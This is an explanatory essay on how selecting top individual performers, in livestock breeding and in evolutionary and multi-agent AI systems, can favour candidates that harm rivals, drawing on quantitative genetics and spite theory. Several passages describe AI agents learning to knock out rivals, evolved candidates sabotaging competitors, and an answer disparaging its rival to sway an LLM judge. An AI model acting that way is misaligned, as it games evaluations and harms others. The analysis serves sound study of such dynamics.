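# Does selecting the top individual performer breed agents that harm their competitors?

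## What is selection of the top performer, and when can one candidate affect another?

Selection of the top performer is a way to improve a population by scoring every member, keeping the highest scorers, making more like them, and repeating. Farmers raise egg yields and growth rates this way. Computer scientists use it on programs, neural networks (whose behaviour depends on large tables of numbers called weights) and prompts (the written instructions people give a language model). A "candidate" is any unit that a breeder or an algorithm scores and then copies or discards, such as a hen, a plant, a program or a set of weights.

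Selecting the top performer assumes that a high score comes from the candidate's own merits. That assumption can fail when hens share a cage. One hen may lay more eggs than her cage-mates because she is a better layer or because she keeps them away from the feed, and her egg count doesn't show which. A breeder who selects her by egg count may therefore be breeding for bullying.

### The loop

A poultry breeder starts with, say, a hundred hens, counts each bird's eggs for a season and breeds from the ten best layers. The chicks resemble their mothers but vary, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, and this variation lets the breeder select again in the next generation. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014), a review of livestock breeding, credits classical methods of this kind with better egg numbers in laying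 hens and faster growth in broilers and pigs.

The software version has the same parts. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He et al., 2026) describes the loop common to systems in which a large language model rewrites programs. For example, a system for planning delivery routes stores a population of route-planning programs with their scores. It draws one or more parents from the population, partly at random but usually favouring high scores. A language model then reads one parent's code and proposes an edit, or reads two parents and merges their ideas. An evaluation function written by the user runs the new program and scores it on how short its routes are. The system adds the program and its score to the population, then draws parents again. Classical evolutionary algorithms change their candidates at random, whereas the language model's edits are reasoned, so a single edit could produce a trick that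 random changes might take thousands of generations to find.

Both examples are cases of individual selection, in which the breeder chooses parents by each candidate's own score. Under group selection the breeder scores whole groups by their average or total and keeps or rejects each group entire, as the geneticist William Muir did with cages of hens. Multilevel selection mixes the two. In the form that Ellen and colleagues give, a candidate's mark is

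own score + g × (sum of its group-mates' scores),

where g is a weight that the breeder sets. At g = 0 the group-mates drop out and only the candidate's own score counts. At g = 1 every member of a group gets the same mark, the group's total, so the breeder is in effect choosing between groups.

### Absolute and relative scores

An egg count is an absolute score, because twenty eggs count as twenty however many the bird in the next cage lays. A rank or a win rate is a relative score, because it depends on how the rivals do. Biologists make a similar distinction for fitness, their measure of reproductive success. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) defines absolute fitness as the number of surviving offspring that an individual can expect to produce, and relative fitness as proportional to its expected share of the next generation.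 In a relative model, a type's next share is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. For example, a type that makes up 20% of the population and is 10% fitter than average grows to 22%.

Smith and colleagues point out that the modeller fixes the population's size in such a model, so the population never shrinks, however low its fitness falls. This is an awkward simplification in biology, but it accurately describes an engineer's training run that keeps a hundred programs per generation whether they are getting better or worse. If the engineer also logs an absolute score, the log will show a decline, but the average win rate will not. Ellen and colleagues note that every fight between two animals has one winner and one loser, so breeding for winners cannot change the average win rate.

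Suppose a farmer breeds only the ten hens that lay the most eggs. Each hen's score is her own egg count, but whether she is selected also depends on how many eggs the others lay. She can get into the top ten by laying more eggs, or because the others lay fewer.

### Direct effects, social effects and the channel between candidates

Whether she has any means of making them lay less is a separate matter, and geneticists have a compact way to write it down. In the model that Ellen and colleagues use, the score of candidate i in a group of n is

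P_i = A_D,i + E_D,i + Σ (A_S,j + E_S,j),

where the sum runs over the n − 1 group-mates j. A_D is the direct effect, the heritable effect of a candidate on its own score. A_S is the social effect, the heritable effect of a candidate on each group-mate's score; the literature also uses the names "associative effect" and "indirect genetic effect". The E terms hold everything that does not pass to offspring, such as a draughty corner of the shed. Deaths from cannibalism among hens make the division concrete. A bird's direct effect on her own survival is her tendency to become or not become a victim, and her social effect is her tendency to peck others.

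In a group of n, a candidate's direct effect (A_D) counts once, on its own performance, and its social effect (A_S) counts n − 1 times, once on each group-mate. Its total breeding value, meaning its heritable contribution to average performance, is therefore A_D + (n − 1)A_S. For example, a hypothetical gene in hens caged in fours might add two eggs to the carrier's own count and take one from each of her three cage-mates, for a total breeding value of 2 − 3 = −1. The breeder would still pick the carrier from a mixed cage, because she lays more than the others. Once every hen in the flock carries the gene, each gains two eggs, loses three because of her cage-mates, and lays one fewer than her ancestors did.

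Now put the same hens in single cages. Nobody can peck a neighbour or block a feeder, so a bird's count depends on her own laying and on luck, and a breeder who takes the best layers gives no reward to harm. The rule for choosing parents has not changed at all. What has gone is the interaction channel, meaning any route by which one candidate's behaviour can change another's score during evaluation. (Single cages don't guarantee gentle hens, though. If the genes that make a bird lay well also happen to make her aggressive, breeding from solitary birds could raise aggression unnoticed, and the breeder would find out when the descendants moved into a shared cage.)

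The same two cases occur in software. The evaluation function measures the route planner's routes with no other candidate present, so unless something leaks between runs, the planner gains nothing from harming a rival. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small programs called warriors run inside one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. The memory does not separate code from data, so a warrior can crash an opponent by writing an illegal instruction into its path. The last warrior running wins, so success depends on disabling the others. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to breed warriors in a loop much like the route planner's.

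Even so, candidates competing for the same places may have no way to affect each other's scores. In Kumar and colleagues' design, each new warrior fights the champions of earlier rounds, which the system no longer alters, and never meets another warrior from its own round. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) breed strategies for a capture-the-flag game and likewise add past champions to a pool of opponents. Such loops can breed great skill at hurting an opponent, but a candidate cannot use that skill to lower a current rival's score, as it could in a shared cage.

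A relative score does not imply a channel either. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) rates prompts by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A language model answers the same task once with each of two prompts, and a debate staged with a language model decides which answer is better. The winner's rating rises by K(1 − e), where K is a constant and e is the winner's chance of winning implied by the two ratings, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. The ratings depend entirely on comparisons between prompts, yet neither prompt can influence the answer the other produces. The separation is good but not perfect, because the judge sees both answers and one that disparaged its competitor might sway the verdict.

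### Three ways that harm arises

People who worry about selection for harm often run together several processes that look alike from outside.

One kind of harm is a by-product of taking resources. A hen with a big appetite leaves less food in the trough for the others. Ecologists call this exploitation competition, which *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* distinguishes from interference competition, where the resource remains but other individuals reduce access to it. In the simplest model of feeding, an animal's intake is aR, where R is the density of food and a is the animal's efficiency at finding it. Whatever one animal eats lowers R and therefore everyone's intake. The animal need not be hostile, and it would eat just as much if the others were absent. The harm still counts as a negative social effect, and a breeder who picks the heaviest animal in the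 pen may be selecting for it.

Rank harm works differently, because it helps a candidate only through comparison with its rivals. Suppose a breeder will keep the better of two hens. Left alone, the first would lay 20 eggs and the second 21. But the first spends time chasing the second off the nest, so she lays one egg fewer and her rival lays three fewer. She wins 19 to 18 and becomes the parent. A breeder who kept every hen that laid more than a fixed number of eggs, say 15, would have given her no reason to do this. Harm that on balance lowers one's own absolute score is spite, as the word applies to scores.

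Biologists define spite more strictly, as harming others at a cost to the actor's own lifetime fitness, which they measure in surviving offspring. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that much supposed spite is selfishness by this definition, because harming others reduces competition and some of the benefit returns to the actor, which they call a feedback benefit. The hen who gave up an egg to win the breeder's choice ended up with more descendants, so by their definition she is selfish. The disagreement is only about whether to count eggs or offspring, but it can easily confuse a reader who moves between the biological and computing literature.

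The remaining process needs no selection among agents. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples on a small grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and then disappears for a while. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set number of frames. A hit earns no reward in itself. Each player is a separate neural network that learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward, and it treats the other player as part of the environment. If a network happens to fire and then has the apples to itself, it collects more reward, so its learning rule can make firing more likely next time. The training process doesn't rank the two players, copy the better one or discard the worse one. If an agent becomes aggressive in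 this setting, it has learned to do so within its own lifetime, and selection is not the cause.

An observer who sees one agent hurt another usually cannot tell which process caused the harm, but the processes respond to different changes. Adding food to the trough should reduce by-product harm. Rank harm should disappear when the victim no longer competes for the same place. Learned harm can persist under any rule for choosing parents, or with no rule at all.

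### What a candidate passes on

Saying that selection "breeds" a trait implies that the trait is inherited. Evolution by natural selection requires variation, retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in success associated with those traits. Biologists call these the Lewontin conditions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to AI agents, which differ in their algorithms and data and which developers can adapt from earlier versions. If hens peck each other only because the light in their shed is too bright, and they have no inherited differences in how they respond to it, a breeder who selects the birds that peck least will not reduce pecking, even after ten generations.

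A hen passes on her genes but not what she has learned. In software, the designer chooses what offspring inherit. For an evolved program, the designer copies the source code. A neural network may keep changing its weights during evaluation, so the designer must decide whether offspring inherit those changes. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) describes two options. In the Darwinian version, the changes count towards the network's score, but the system then discards them, and offspring start from the parent's original weights. In the Lamarckian version, named after the naturalist who held that animals inherit what their parents acquired, the system saves the changed weights and passes them to the offspring.

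Inheritance can also be partial. In the robots of *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a Lamarckian offspring may start learning from the eight best controllers its parent tried, or from the controller settings of its parent's best episode. In the version that learns from reward, the offspring does not inherit its parent's critic, the network that estimates how well the robot is doing, and has to train a new one from random values. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which is Lamarckian because weak networks copy the trained weights of stronger ones.

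The choice between Lamarckian and Darwinian copying affects how learned harm can become bred harm. Suppose a network learns during evaluation to knock out its rivals, and scores well because of it. Under Lamarckian copying, the next generation starts with the habit, so the learned behaviour becomes a bred trait. Under Darwinian copying, the next generation doesn't inherit the habit, but starting weights that make it easy to learn can still spread, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

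Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare Darwinian adaptation with inheritance of learning in a mathematical model of a population whose environment has changed. Darwinian adaptation spreads individuals who already have the right behaviour, so it can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the outset. Inheritance of learning doesn't depend on how common they are at the start. The model covers adaptation to an environment and includes no sabotage, but the reasoning plausibly carries over, so a way of harming rivals that no network had at the start could still build up if networks learn it and their copies keep it.

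When the candidates are prompts, the heritable part is the text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes methods that treat prompts as "genes" in a population, keep the ones that do well on a task, and have a language model merge two parents into a child. One such method, Promptbreeder, also evolves the instructions for rewriting prompts, so the way prompts vary is heritable too. The language model that reads the prompts usually stays the same, so every candidate shares any tendency in the model itself, such as a tendency to undercut other agents. Selecting among prompts cannot add or remove that tendency, but it can spread wording that elicits it.

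Selecting the top individual performer can breed agents that harm their competitors only if there is an interaction channel between candidates competing for the same places. The candidates must also differ in how much harm they do, in ways that their copies inherit, and doing harm must go together with a better score or rank. The outcome also depends on how closely the victims resemble the harmer in heritable traits, because a candidate grouped with copies of itself suffers the same harm it inflicts.

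## When does breeding from the best individuals lower everyone's performance?

Breeders have long known that a vigorous plant can stunt the plants around it. In 1955 the geneticist Sakai argued that competitive ability is a heritable trait, like yield or height, so selection can change it. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, turned this idea into a general model of direct and social effects. The textbook chapter *Associative Effects* calls Griffing's papers classical but largely ignored, and builds on them to predict when breeding from the highest scorers will raise or lower the average.

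### From one generation to the next

Suppose a breeder randomly assigns unrelated candidates to groups of n. Each candidate's score is the sum of its own direct effect, the social effects of its n − 1 group-mates, and chance. On average, offspring inherit the mean of their parents' total breeding values, A_D + (n − 1)A_S. The population's average therefore rises if the chosen parents' total breeding values are above average and falls if they are below. The breeder sees only scores, so the outcome depends on whether candidates with high scores tend to have high total breeding values.

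*Associative Effects* gives an example in which high individual performance is a bad sign. Four candidates form a group in a population whose average score is 20, and chance does not affect the scores.

| Candidate | Direct effect | Social effect on each mate | Total breeding value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | −4 | −3 | 33 |
| 2 | +5 | −1 | +2 | 26 |
| 3 | −6 | +2 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | −8 | +3 | +1 | 9 |

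Candidate 1 scores 33 because it has a strong direct effect and its three groupmates together add 4 to its score. It lowers each groupmate's score by 4, a total loss of 12 that doesn't show in its own score. Crossing the two top scorers produces offspring that average 19.5, while crossing the two bottom scorers produces offspring that average 20.5. The best cross, between candidates 2 and 4, averages 21.5.

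Whether the same thing happens across a whole population depends on two statistics. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is positive if candidates high on one tend to be high on the other, and negative if they tend to be low on the other.

The breeder needs the covariance between a candidate's score and its total breeding value, which comes from comparing the parts of each. The candidate's direct effect appears in both, so it contributes its variance. The direct effect in the score may also covary with the candidate's social effect, which counts n − 1 times in the total breeding value. The group-mates' social effects and chance have no connection with the candidate's own genes, so they contribute nothing. The result, which we can call the response term, is

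var(A_D) + (n − 1) × cov(A_D, A_S).

The average changes each generation by the response term times the intensity of selection, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The intensity is how far the chosen parents' average score is above the population's, in standard deviations, and it is about 1.4 if the breeder keeps the best fifth. The intensity and the standard deviation are both positive, so the average rises when the response term is positive and falls when it is negative. *Associative Effects* credits Griffing with the result for pairs and gives it for groups of any size.

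### How harm spreads

The response term does not include the variance of the social effects. A hen's pecking lowers her cage-mates' egg counts but not her own, so its effect is missing from her own count but included in the cage's total. Peeters, Ellen and Bijma (2013) show in *Using pooled data to estimate variance components and breeding values for traits* that a group's summed score contains every member's total breeding value, including the harm she does to others, although the direct and social parts can't be separated from the sum.

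In this model, harm spreads only if the genes that harm others also raise an individual's own output. For example, a hen who grabs more of the feed lays more eggs and leaves less for the others, so the same genes raise her direct effect and lower her social effect, making the covariance negative. In Ellen and colleagues' example of cannibalism, the covariance for survival is negative if birds that attack others tend to survive better themselves. *Prospects for the Analysis and Reduction of Damaging Behaviour in Group-Housed Livestock*, a review of pig breeding, links a negative covariance to competition for limited food and space, and a positive one to cooperation.

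Disease might produce a positive covariance. A hen that fights off parasites could lay more eggs and also pass fewer parasites to her neighbours. In that case, a breeder who selected hens only for egg count would also improve the flock's social effects.

If the covariance is zero, social effects add nothing to the response to selection, however much they vary. Wolf notes in *The role of social effects in selection for animal improvement* that the breeder can then be unable to use a major part of a population's genetic variance. Genes that made a hen crack her neighbours' eggs without changing her own laying would spread or disappear only by chance. This assumes that the breeder chooses from a large flock, where a hen's few cage-mates are a negligible share of the birds she competes with for selection.

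Estimating these quantities doesn't require watching the birds. As Ellen and colleagues explain, breeders can fit the model to ordinary production records and use the family relationships in those records to separate direct from social effects. If the cage mates of one family's hens consistently do badly, regardless of which birds they are, that family probably has a harmful social effect.

*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) summarises Griffing's result as showing that, if direct and social effects are negatively correlated, individual selection works against the breeder's goals and increases harmful interactions. These two outcomes have different conditions. Any negative covariance makes harmful interactions more common, but the average falls only if the covariance, multiplied by the number of group-mates, is larger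 in magnitude than the variance of the direct effects. For example, if each extra egg a hen owes to her genes reduces each cage-mate's laying by 0.3 of an egg, three cage-mates lose 0.9 of an egg between them and the flock's average still rises slightly. With four cage-mates, the loss is 1.2 eggs and the average falls.

Harm can therefore increase for a long time while the average is still rising. *Associative Effects* works through a case with groups of six, a direct variance of 500, a social variance of 50 and a correlation of −0.25 between the two effects. For each unit of selection intensity, better direct effects add 14.7 to the average score and worse social effects from five group-mates subtract 5.8, for a net gain of 8.9. A breeder who sees only the net gain can't tell that increased harm has cancelled about two-fifths of the improvement from direct effects.

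### The same candidates in groups of four and five

For a trait with a direct variance of 1 and a direct-social covariance of −0.3, the response term in groups of four is 1 + 3 × (−0.3) = +0.1, so the average rises slightly. With the same genes and selection rule, the term in groups of five is 1 + 4 × (−0.3) = −0.2, so the average falls. If the standard deviation of the scores is 2 and the breeder keeps the best fifth, the average in groups of five falls by about 0.14 per generation.

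Fisher and Pruitt, in *Opposite responses to selection and where to find them*, group breeding results of this kind with traits in nature that seem to harm the individuals that have them. The numbers in the example are mild compared with those for quail. For the body weight of quail living sixteen to a cage, *Associative Effects* gives estimates of −48.8 for the response term and only 33.7 for the direct variance.

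The number of group-mates matters again if candidates move from one kind of housing to another. If the breeder selects the same birds in single cages, the direct effect improves by 1, in the units of the response term, and the social effect worsens by 0.3. The offspring do better than their parents when housed alone but worse in cages of five, where each bird has four cage-mates and the net change is 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2. Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, found that when selection takes place in groups of one size and performance is measured in groups of another, neither individual nor group selection guarantees that the average will not fall.

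### Adding relatives

All of this assumes that group-mates are unrelated. If they are sisters, a hen who inherits a tendency to peck probably lives with others who have inherited it too, and they peck her. Her egg count then contains some information about her effect on others, because it depends partly on how her relatives treat her.

Forty years after Griffing's first paper, Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk, in *Multilevel selection 1*, published a general theory that takes this into account. If every pair in a group has relatedness r, the response term becomes

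r × var(total breeding value) + (1 − r) × [var(A_D) + (n − 1) × cov(A_D, A_S)].

The bracket is the old response term for strangers. The variance of the total breeding value is

var(A_D) + 2(n − 1) × cov(A_D, A_S) + (n − 1)² × var(A_S),

which for the groups of five comes to 1 − 2.4 + 3.2 = 1.8. The social variance was only a fifth of the direct variance, but multiplied by 16 it becomes the largest part of the total. *Associative Effects* notes that some early papers left out this multiplication and so tended to play down social effects.

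The heritable variation can exceed the total variation in the scores, which is impossible for an ordinary trait. In one of the chapter's examples, with groups of ten, the scores have a variance of 19 and the total breeding values have a variance of 28.3. This can happen because a candidate's social effect is spread over nine other scores, so a breeder who looks at one score at a time doesn't see the total effect.

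With these numbers the response term for groups of five is

r × 1.8 + (1 − r) × (−0.2) = 2r − 0.2.

The change in average performance is zero when relatedness (r) is 0.1 and positive above that. Half-sisters have a relatedness of 0.25, so groups of half-sisters are well above the threshold. Ellen and colleagues also observe that limited relatedness is usually enough for average performance to improve.

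But harm can keep spreading even while the average rises. By the formulas in *Associative Effects*, the change in the social effect alone is proportional to cov(A_D, A_S) + r(n − 1) × var(A_S). In the example this is −0.3 + 0.8r, which is negative when r is below 0.375. The table splits the response into its parts, in the same units as the response term.

| Relatedness in groups of five | Change in direct effect | Change in social effect on each mate | Change in average score |
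|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strangers) | +1.00 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | +0.88 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 0.25 (half-sisters) | +0.70 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 (full sisters) | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.80 |
| 1 (clones) | −0.20 | +0.50 | +1.80 |

When birds are grouped with half-sisters, scores improve every generation even though each bird harms its neighbours slightly more than its mother did. With full sisters, scores improve and the harm declines. Among clones, selection even sacrifices some of a bird's direct effect on its own performance, because a candidate surrounded by copies of itself gains more from good neighbours than from taking more for itself.

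### What the model assumes

The model assumes that effects add up. In the model, a bully reduces a timid hen's laying by the same number of eggs as a bold hen's, and two bullies reduce it by exactly twice as much as one. But real animals respond to each other, and a hen who gets pecked may peck back or stop feeding. *Phenotypic and Evolutionary Consequences of Social Behaviours* shows that interactions can change the direct effects as well as create social ones, and that the two changes can cancel or reinforce each other. The formula also describes only the next generation. Muir and colleagues point out that selection alters the variances and covariances, so a breeder can't rely on today's estimates to predict the result twenty generations later.

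Another assumption is that a candidate affects every group-mate equally. This may be nearly true in a cage of four hens. In a large cattle feedlot, *Associative Effects* notes, an animal probably interacts with only some of the others, so n in the formula should be smaller than the number of animals in the pen. The effect may also depend on distance or on how much time two animals spend together. Animals may also treat kin differently from strangers, which would make the calculation inaccurate for groups of sisters.

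The assumption most likely to reverse the answer is that a social effect on each group-mate stays the same size however large the group is. *Associative Effects* describes two extremes, full dilution and no dilution. An animal that eats 500 grams a day from a fixed supply takes 500 grams from its group-mates in total, so each mate loses less in a larger group. A large tree shades every plant beneath it, and adding another plant does not reduce the shade on the rest.

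Geneticists capture the range between these extremes with a dilution parameter, d. The social effect in a group of n is the effect in a pair divided by (n − 1)^d, so d = 0 means no dilution and d = 1 means full dilution. The response term for strangers becomes

var(A_D) + (n − 1)^(1 − d) × (covariance in pairs).

Suppose the −0.3 in the worked example had come from pairs. The average would then start to fall at groups of five with no dilution, as before, and at groups of thirteen with d = 0.5. With full dilution, the response term is +0.7 at every group size, so individual selection always raises the average.

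Ellen and colleagues think that social effects are probably smaller in larger groups for most traits. If so, a breeder who measures the covariance in small groups and assumes no dilution will be too pessimistic about large ones. This matters in practice because group sizes vary. *Models with indirect genetic effects depending on group sizes* gives average sizes of 5 to 40 for laying hens and 8 to 15 for pigs.

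Even with full dilution, the average can fall, but only if a candidate reduces the others' total output by more than it raises its own. If a hen eats feed that her neighbours would have turned into eggs just as efficiently, she gains as many eggs as they lose and the average doesn't change. The average falls only when something is wasted, for example when hens trample feed into the litter or injure other birds, which then lay fewer eggs.

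### Contests in which the average cannot change

In a contest with one winner and one loser, the average win rate is always one half, and the model reproduces this. The social effect is the direct effect, A_D, with the sign reversed, so with one opponent the total breeding value is A_D − A_D = 0 for every candidate. The response term is therefore zero for strangers, and relatedness doesn't change this because the total breeding value has zero variance.

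*Genetic correlations of direct and indirect genetic components of social dominance* (Tuliozi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2023) examines a contest of this kind among cattle in the Aosta region of the Italian Alps. In a traditional tournament, two cows face each other until one backs down, usually after little or no physical contact. Breeders rank cows by their victories and select for fighting ability. The researchers used 37,996 contests between 8,789 cows over 20 years to estimate how much a cow's own genes and her opponent's genes influenced the result.

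Heritability, the share of variation that comes from inherited differences, was about 0.13 for the cow's own genes and 0.12 for her opponent's. The genetic correlation between the two effects was −0.99 and the total heritability was about 0.003, close to the −1 and 0 that the arithmetic requires.

Selection still changed the cows. Estimated breeding values for winning rose considerably among cows born between 2000 and 2015, by more than random drift could explain. The cows were getting better at winning, but so were their opponents, which Tuliozi and colleagues call a "treadmill of competition".

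The harm appeared in traits that the contest does not score. Genes for winning tended to be linked to a longer wait between calving and the next conception (a genetic correlation of 0.37), more signs of udder inflammation (0.34) and less milk (−0.19). Over the same years, breeding values for udder inflammation, front muscle and chest depth rose by more than genetic drift would predict. The evidence that selection for winning caused these changes is weaker than the evidence for the correlations, because breeders also select these cattle for milk and meat. Selection for meat could explain some of the extra muscle. Fertility showed no clear trend, despite its genetic link with winning.

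## When does harming a rival pay although the harmer gains nothing directly?

A hen who cracks her neighbours' eggs but lays no more herself gains almost nothing when a breeder selects from a large flock. In a small flock, the same damage can get her selected as a parent, even if she loses some of her own eggs by doing it.

### The price of a bigger lead

Suppose N candidates compete and selection favours those with the biggest lead, meaning a candidate's own score minus the average score of the other N − 1. One candidate gives up c points in order to take b points from a single rival. Its own score falls by c and the others' average falls by b/(N − 1), so its lead grows only if

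b/(N − 1) > c.

Suppose a hen loses one egg of her own for every five she destroys in a rival's nest. In a flock of five, destroying five eggs lowers the other four hens' average by 1.25, so her lead over that average grows by 0.25. In a flock of six, the others' average falls by one egg and her lead stays the same. In a flock of 101, their average falls by only 0.05, so her lead shrinks by 0.95.

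Group size stops mattering if the damage reaches every rival. A hen who fouls the only water trough might reduce each other hen's output by b eggs, which lowers their average by b even in a flock of ten thousand. She gains relative to them whenever b is greater than c, the number of eggs she loses herself. Damage confined to a cage helps her much less. In a flock of a hundred housed in fours, a hen who harms her three cage-mates equally must reduce each one's output by 33 eggs to make up for losing one of her own.

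Each bystander benefits more than the harmer does. In the flock of five, the harmer's lead grows by 0.25, but the lead of each of the three bystanders grows by 1.5, because two of their rivals have lost eggs and they have lost none themselves. The trait can still spread because the victim also lacks it, so hens without the trait lose 1.25 eggs on average, while the hen with it loses one.

Harming also keeps its advantage as it becomes common. If every harmer picks her victim at random, all the hens are equally exposed to attack, except that a harmer never attacks herself. That exemption is worth b/(N − 1) on average, however many harmers there are. If five hens who each used to lay 20 eggs all became harmers, they would average 14, each losing one egg by attacking and five by being attacked. A hen who then stopped attacking would lay 15, but the other four would average 15.25, so selection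 on the lead would work against her.

### When only the winner is copied

A candidate's lead over the average is the right measure if its number of offspring is proportional to that lead. But many breeders and algorithms keep only the best candidates, and then the rivals that matter are the ones keeping a candidate from being selected.

Suppose three candidates score 10, 9 and 7, and only the top one will be copied. The second candidate lowers its own score by 0.5 to lower the leader's by 2. The scores become 8, 8.5 and 7, so the second candidate wins, and the average falls from 8.67 to 7.83. The attack also satisfies the b/(N − 1) rule, since 2/2 is more than 0.5. With 97 more candidates that score 7, the attack fails the rule, since 2/99 is only about 0.02, but the attacker still wins. A large population therefore gives little protection if a candidate can single out the rival just ahead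 of it.

The same attack doesn't help the candidate with 7. If it gives up 0.5 of its own score to lower the leader's by 2, the scores become 8, 9 and 6.5, and the candidate with 9 wins. Under winner-take-all selection, sabotage helps candidates close to the top, who are also the most likely to be copied.

With a hundred candidates, the attack lowers the average by only 0.025, which a breeder would hardly notice. But if the breeder then copies the winner and each copy attacks another, the copies average 9 − 0.5 − 2 = 6.5. Copies of the losing candidate would have averaged 10 if they did not attack each other.

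### Hamilton's negative relatedness

The biologist W. D. Hamilton reached the same inequality from genetics in 1970. Under his rule for social behaviour, better known for explaining altruism, a costly act can spread if R × B > C, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is their relatedness. Harm has a negative B, so costly harm can spread only if R is negative too.

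A negative relatedness sounds impossible to anyone who thinks of it as the share of genes that two relatives have in common. But relatedness compares two individuals with the population average, and a rival can be less like the actor than average. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, gives the calculation. An individual's average relatedness to its whole population, itself included, has to be zero. It makes up 1/N of that population and has a relatedness of 1 to itself, so

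(1/N) × 1 + ((N − 1)/N) × R = 0,

which gives R = −1/(N − 1). Putting this into Hamilton's rule with B = −b gives b/(N − 1) > c again.

Relatedness to a rival is −1 in a population of two, −0.25 in one of five and −0.01 in one of 101. Hamilton concluded that spite needs tiny populations. Gardner quotes him dismissing it as the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

Patel and colleagues accept the inequality but call the harm selfish. They would say the same of the hen that gave up an egg to be chosen by the breeder. In their model, the harmer's own offspring get about 1/N of the places that victims lose, a return that isn't visible in the term with −1/(N − 1).

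Their test case is the "super-territory", a territory larger than its owner needs. Earlier modellers had explained such territories as spite, because they shut others out while also harming the owner. Patel and colleagues reanalysed the model and found the same best territory size as before, 1/(aN), where a is the number of offspring lost per extra unit of territory and N is the population size. Halving the population doubles the best size whether or not the behaviour is called spite, so a breeder who only wants to know whether harm will spread can ignore the dispute.

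The definition of spite affects where to look for it. By Patel and colleagues' definition, an animal is spiteful only if it harms individuals who are genetically less similar to it than those who benefit. This kind of spite requires some way of telling the two groups apart, and it can work in a large population.

### What survives in a small population

In game theory, an evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once everybody uses it. The standard definition assumes an infinite population, where one player's behaviour has no effect on the average. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to finite populations and found that players using a stable strategy act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This spite is stronger in smaller populations.

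*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) gives a numerical example with four players in two separate two-player games. Each player starts with a payoff of 2. One player then tries a new strategy that leaves it with −1 and its opponent with −10. That player is worse off than before, but its strategy can spread because the other three now average (−10 + 2 + 2)/3 = −2. The strategy lowers the player's own payoff by 3 but lowers the average of the other three by 12/3 = 4.

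Ireland doubts that anyone would imitate a bankrupt player, and adds the condition that a new strategy must at least break even. This rules out the example above, but it doesn't restore the original payoffs in general. In Ireland's model of competing firms, where overproduction would otherwise have driven everyone into losses, the condition leaves every firm with exactly zero profit, because a minimum score can stop the decline only at the minimum.

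For the firms, the pressure to harm rivals also depends on the number of competitors. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and extra output lowers the price its rivals receive. Suppose each market contains two firms, and a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1%. If firms compare themselves with a very large number of others, the stable markup is 50% of the price, the same as when each firm simply maximises its own profit. With four firms in two markets, it is 33%. With only two firms in total, it is zero, because each raises output to stay ahead of the other.

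Copying the better scorer can also leave both players worse off. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) analyses a player who switches to the opponent's last move whenever the opponent scored more. In one of its examples, the game of chicken, two players get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose both start by swerving and the opponent then goes straight in every later round. The opponent wins the first of these rounds by 4 to 1, the imitator copies it, and from then on both score 0.

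A player who swerved at this point would raise its own score from 0 to 1 and its opponent's to 4, so a player who copies the better scorer would not swerve. Duersch and colleagues still count the game as a success for imitation, because the imitator never falls more than 3 points behind in total. They took up the question after an experiment in which people played a market game against computer programs and easily beat all of them except the one that imitated the more successful player. But being hard to beat doesn't guarantee a good score, since both players may do badly.

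The standard replicator equation models evolution by letting strategies grow according to their payoff against the whole population. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) point out in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* that this equation rules out spite from the start, and they propose a version that bases selection on local outcomes instead.

### Who counts as a competitor

The N in the rule is the number of candidates competing for the same places, which may be far smaller than the population. Gardner and West (2004) use this point in *Spite and the scale of competition* to argue that the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had assumed. They also argue that earlier models in which spite evolved had often assumed local competition without acknowledging it.

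Suppose candidates live in groups of n, and a share a of each candidate's competition comes from its group-mates. The rest comes from a population too large for it to affect. Taking b from one group-mate now lowers the average competitor's score by a × b/(n − 1), so harm pays if

a × b/(n − 1) > c.

In a cage of five, a hen who gives up one egg to destroy five of her cage-mates' eggs improves her chance of being selected only if more than 80% of her competition is with those cage-mates.

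A breeder sets this share, perhaps without realising it. Keeping the best hen from each cage makes all competition local, so even in a flock of thousands a hen needs to beat only the four birds she can peck. Ranking the whole flock together makes a equal to (n − 1)/(N − 1), and the condition becomes b/(N − 1) > c again. Taking one bird from every cage gives each hen the strongest reason to harm the others, though it may seem the careful choice to a breeder who worries about inbreeding.

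### Spite in nature

Biologists have several reasons to expect little spite in nature. Most populations are large, so harming one rival hardly changes the population's average fitness. Any benefit from the harm goes mostly to bystanders. And an animal that harms a competitor usually gains food, mates or space, which makes the behaviour selfish rather than spiteful.

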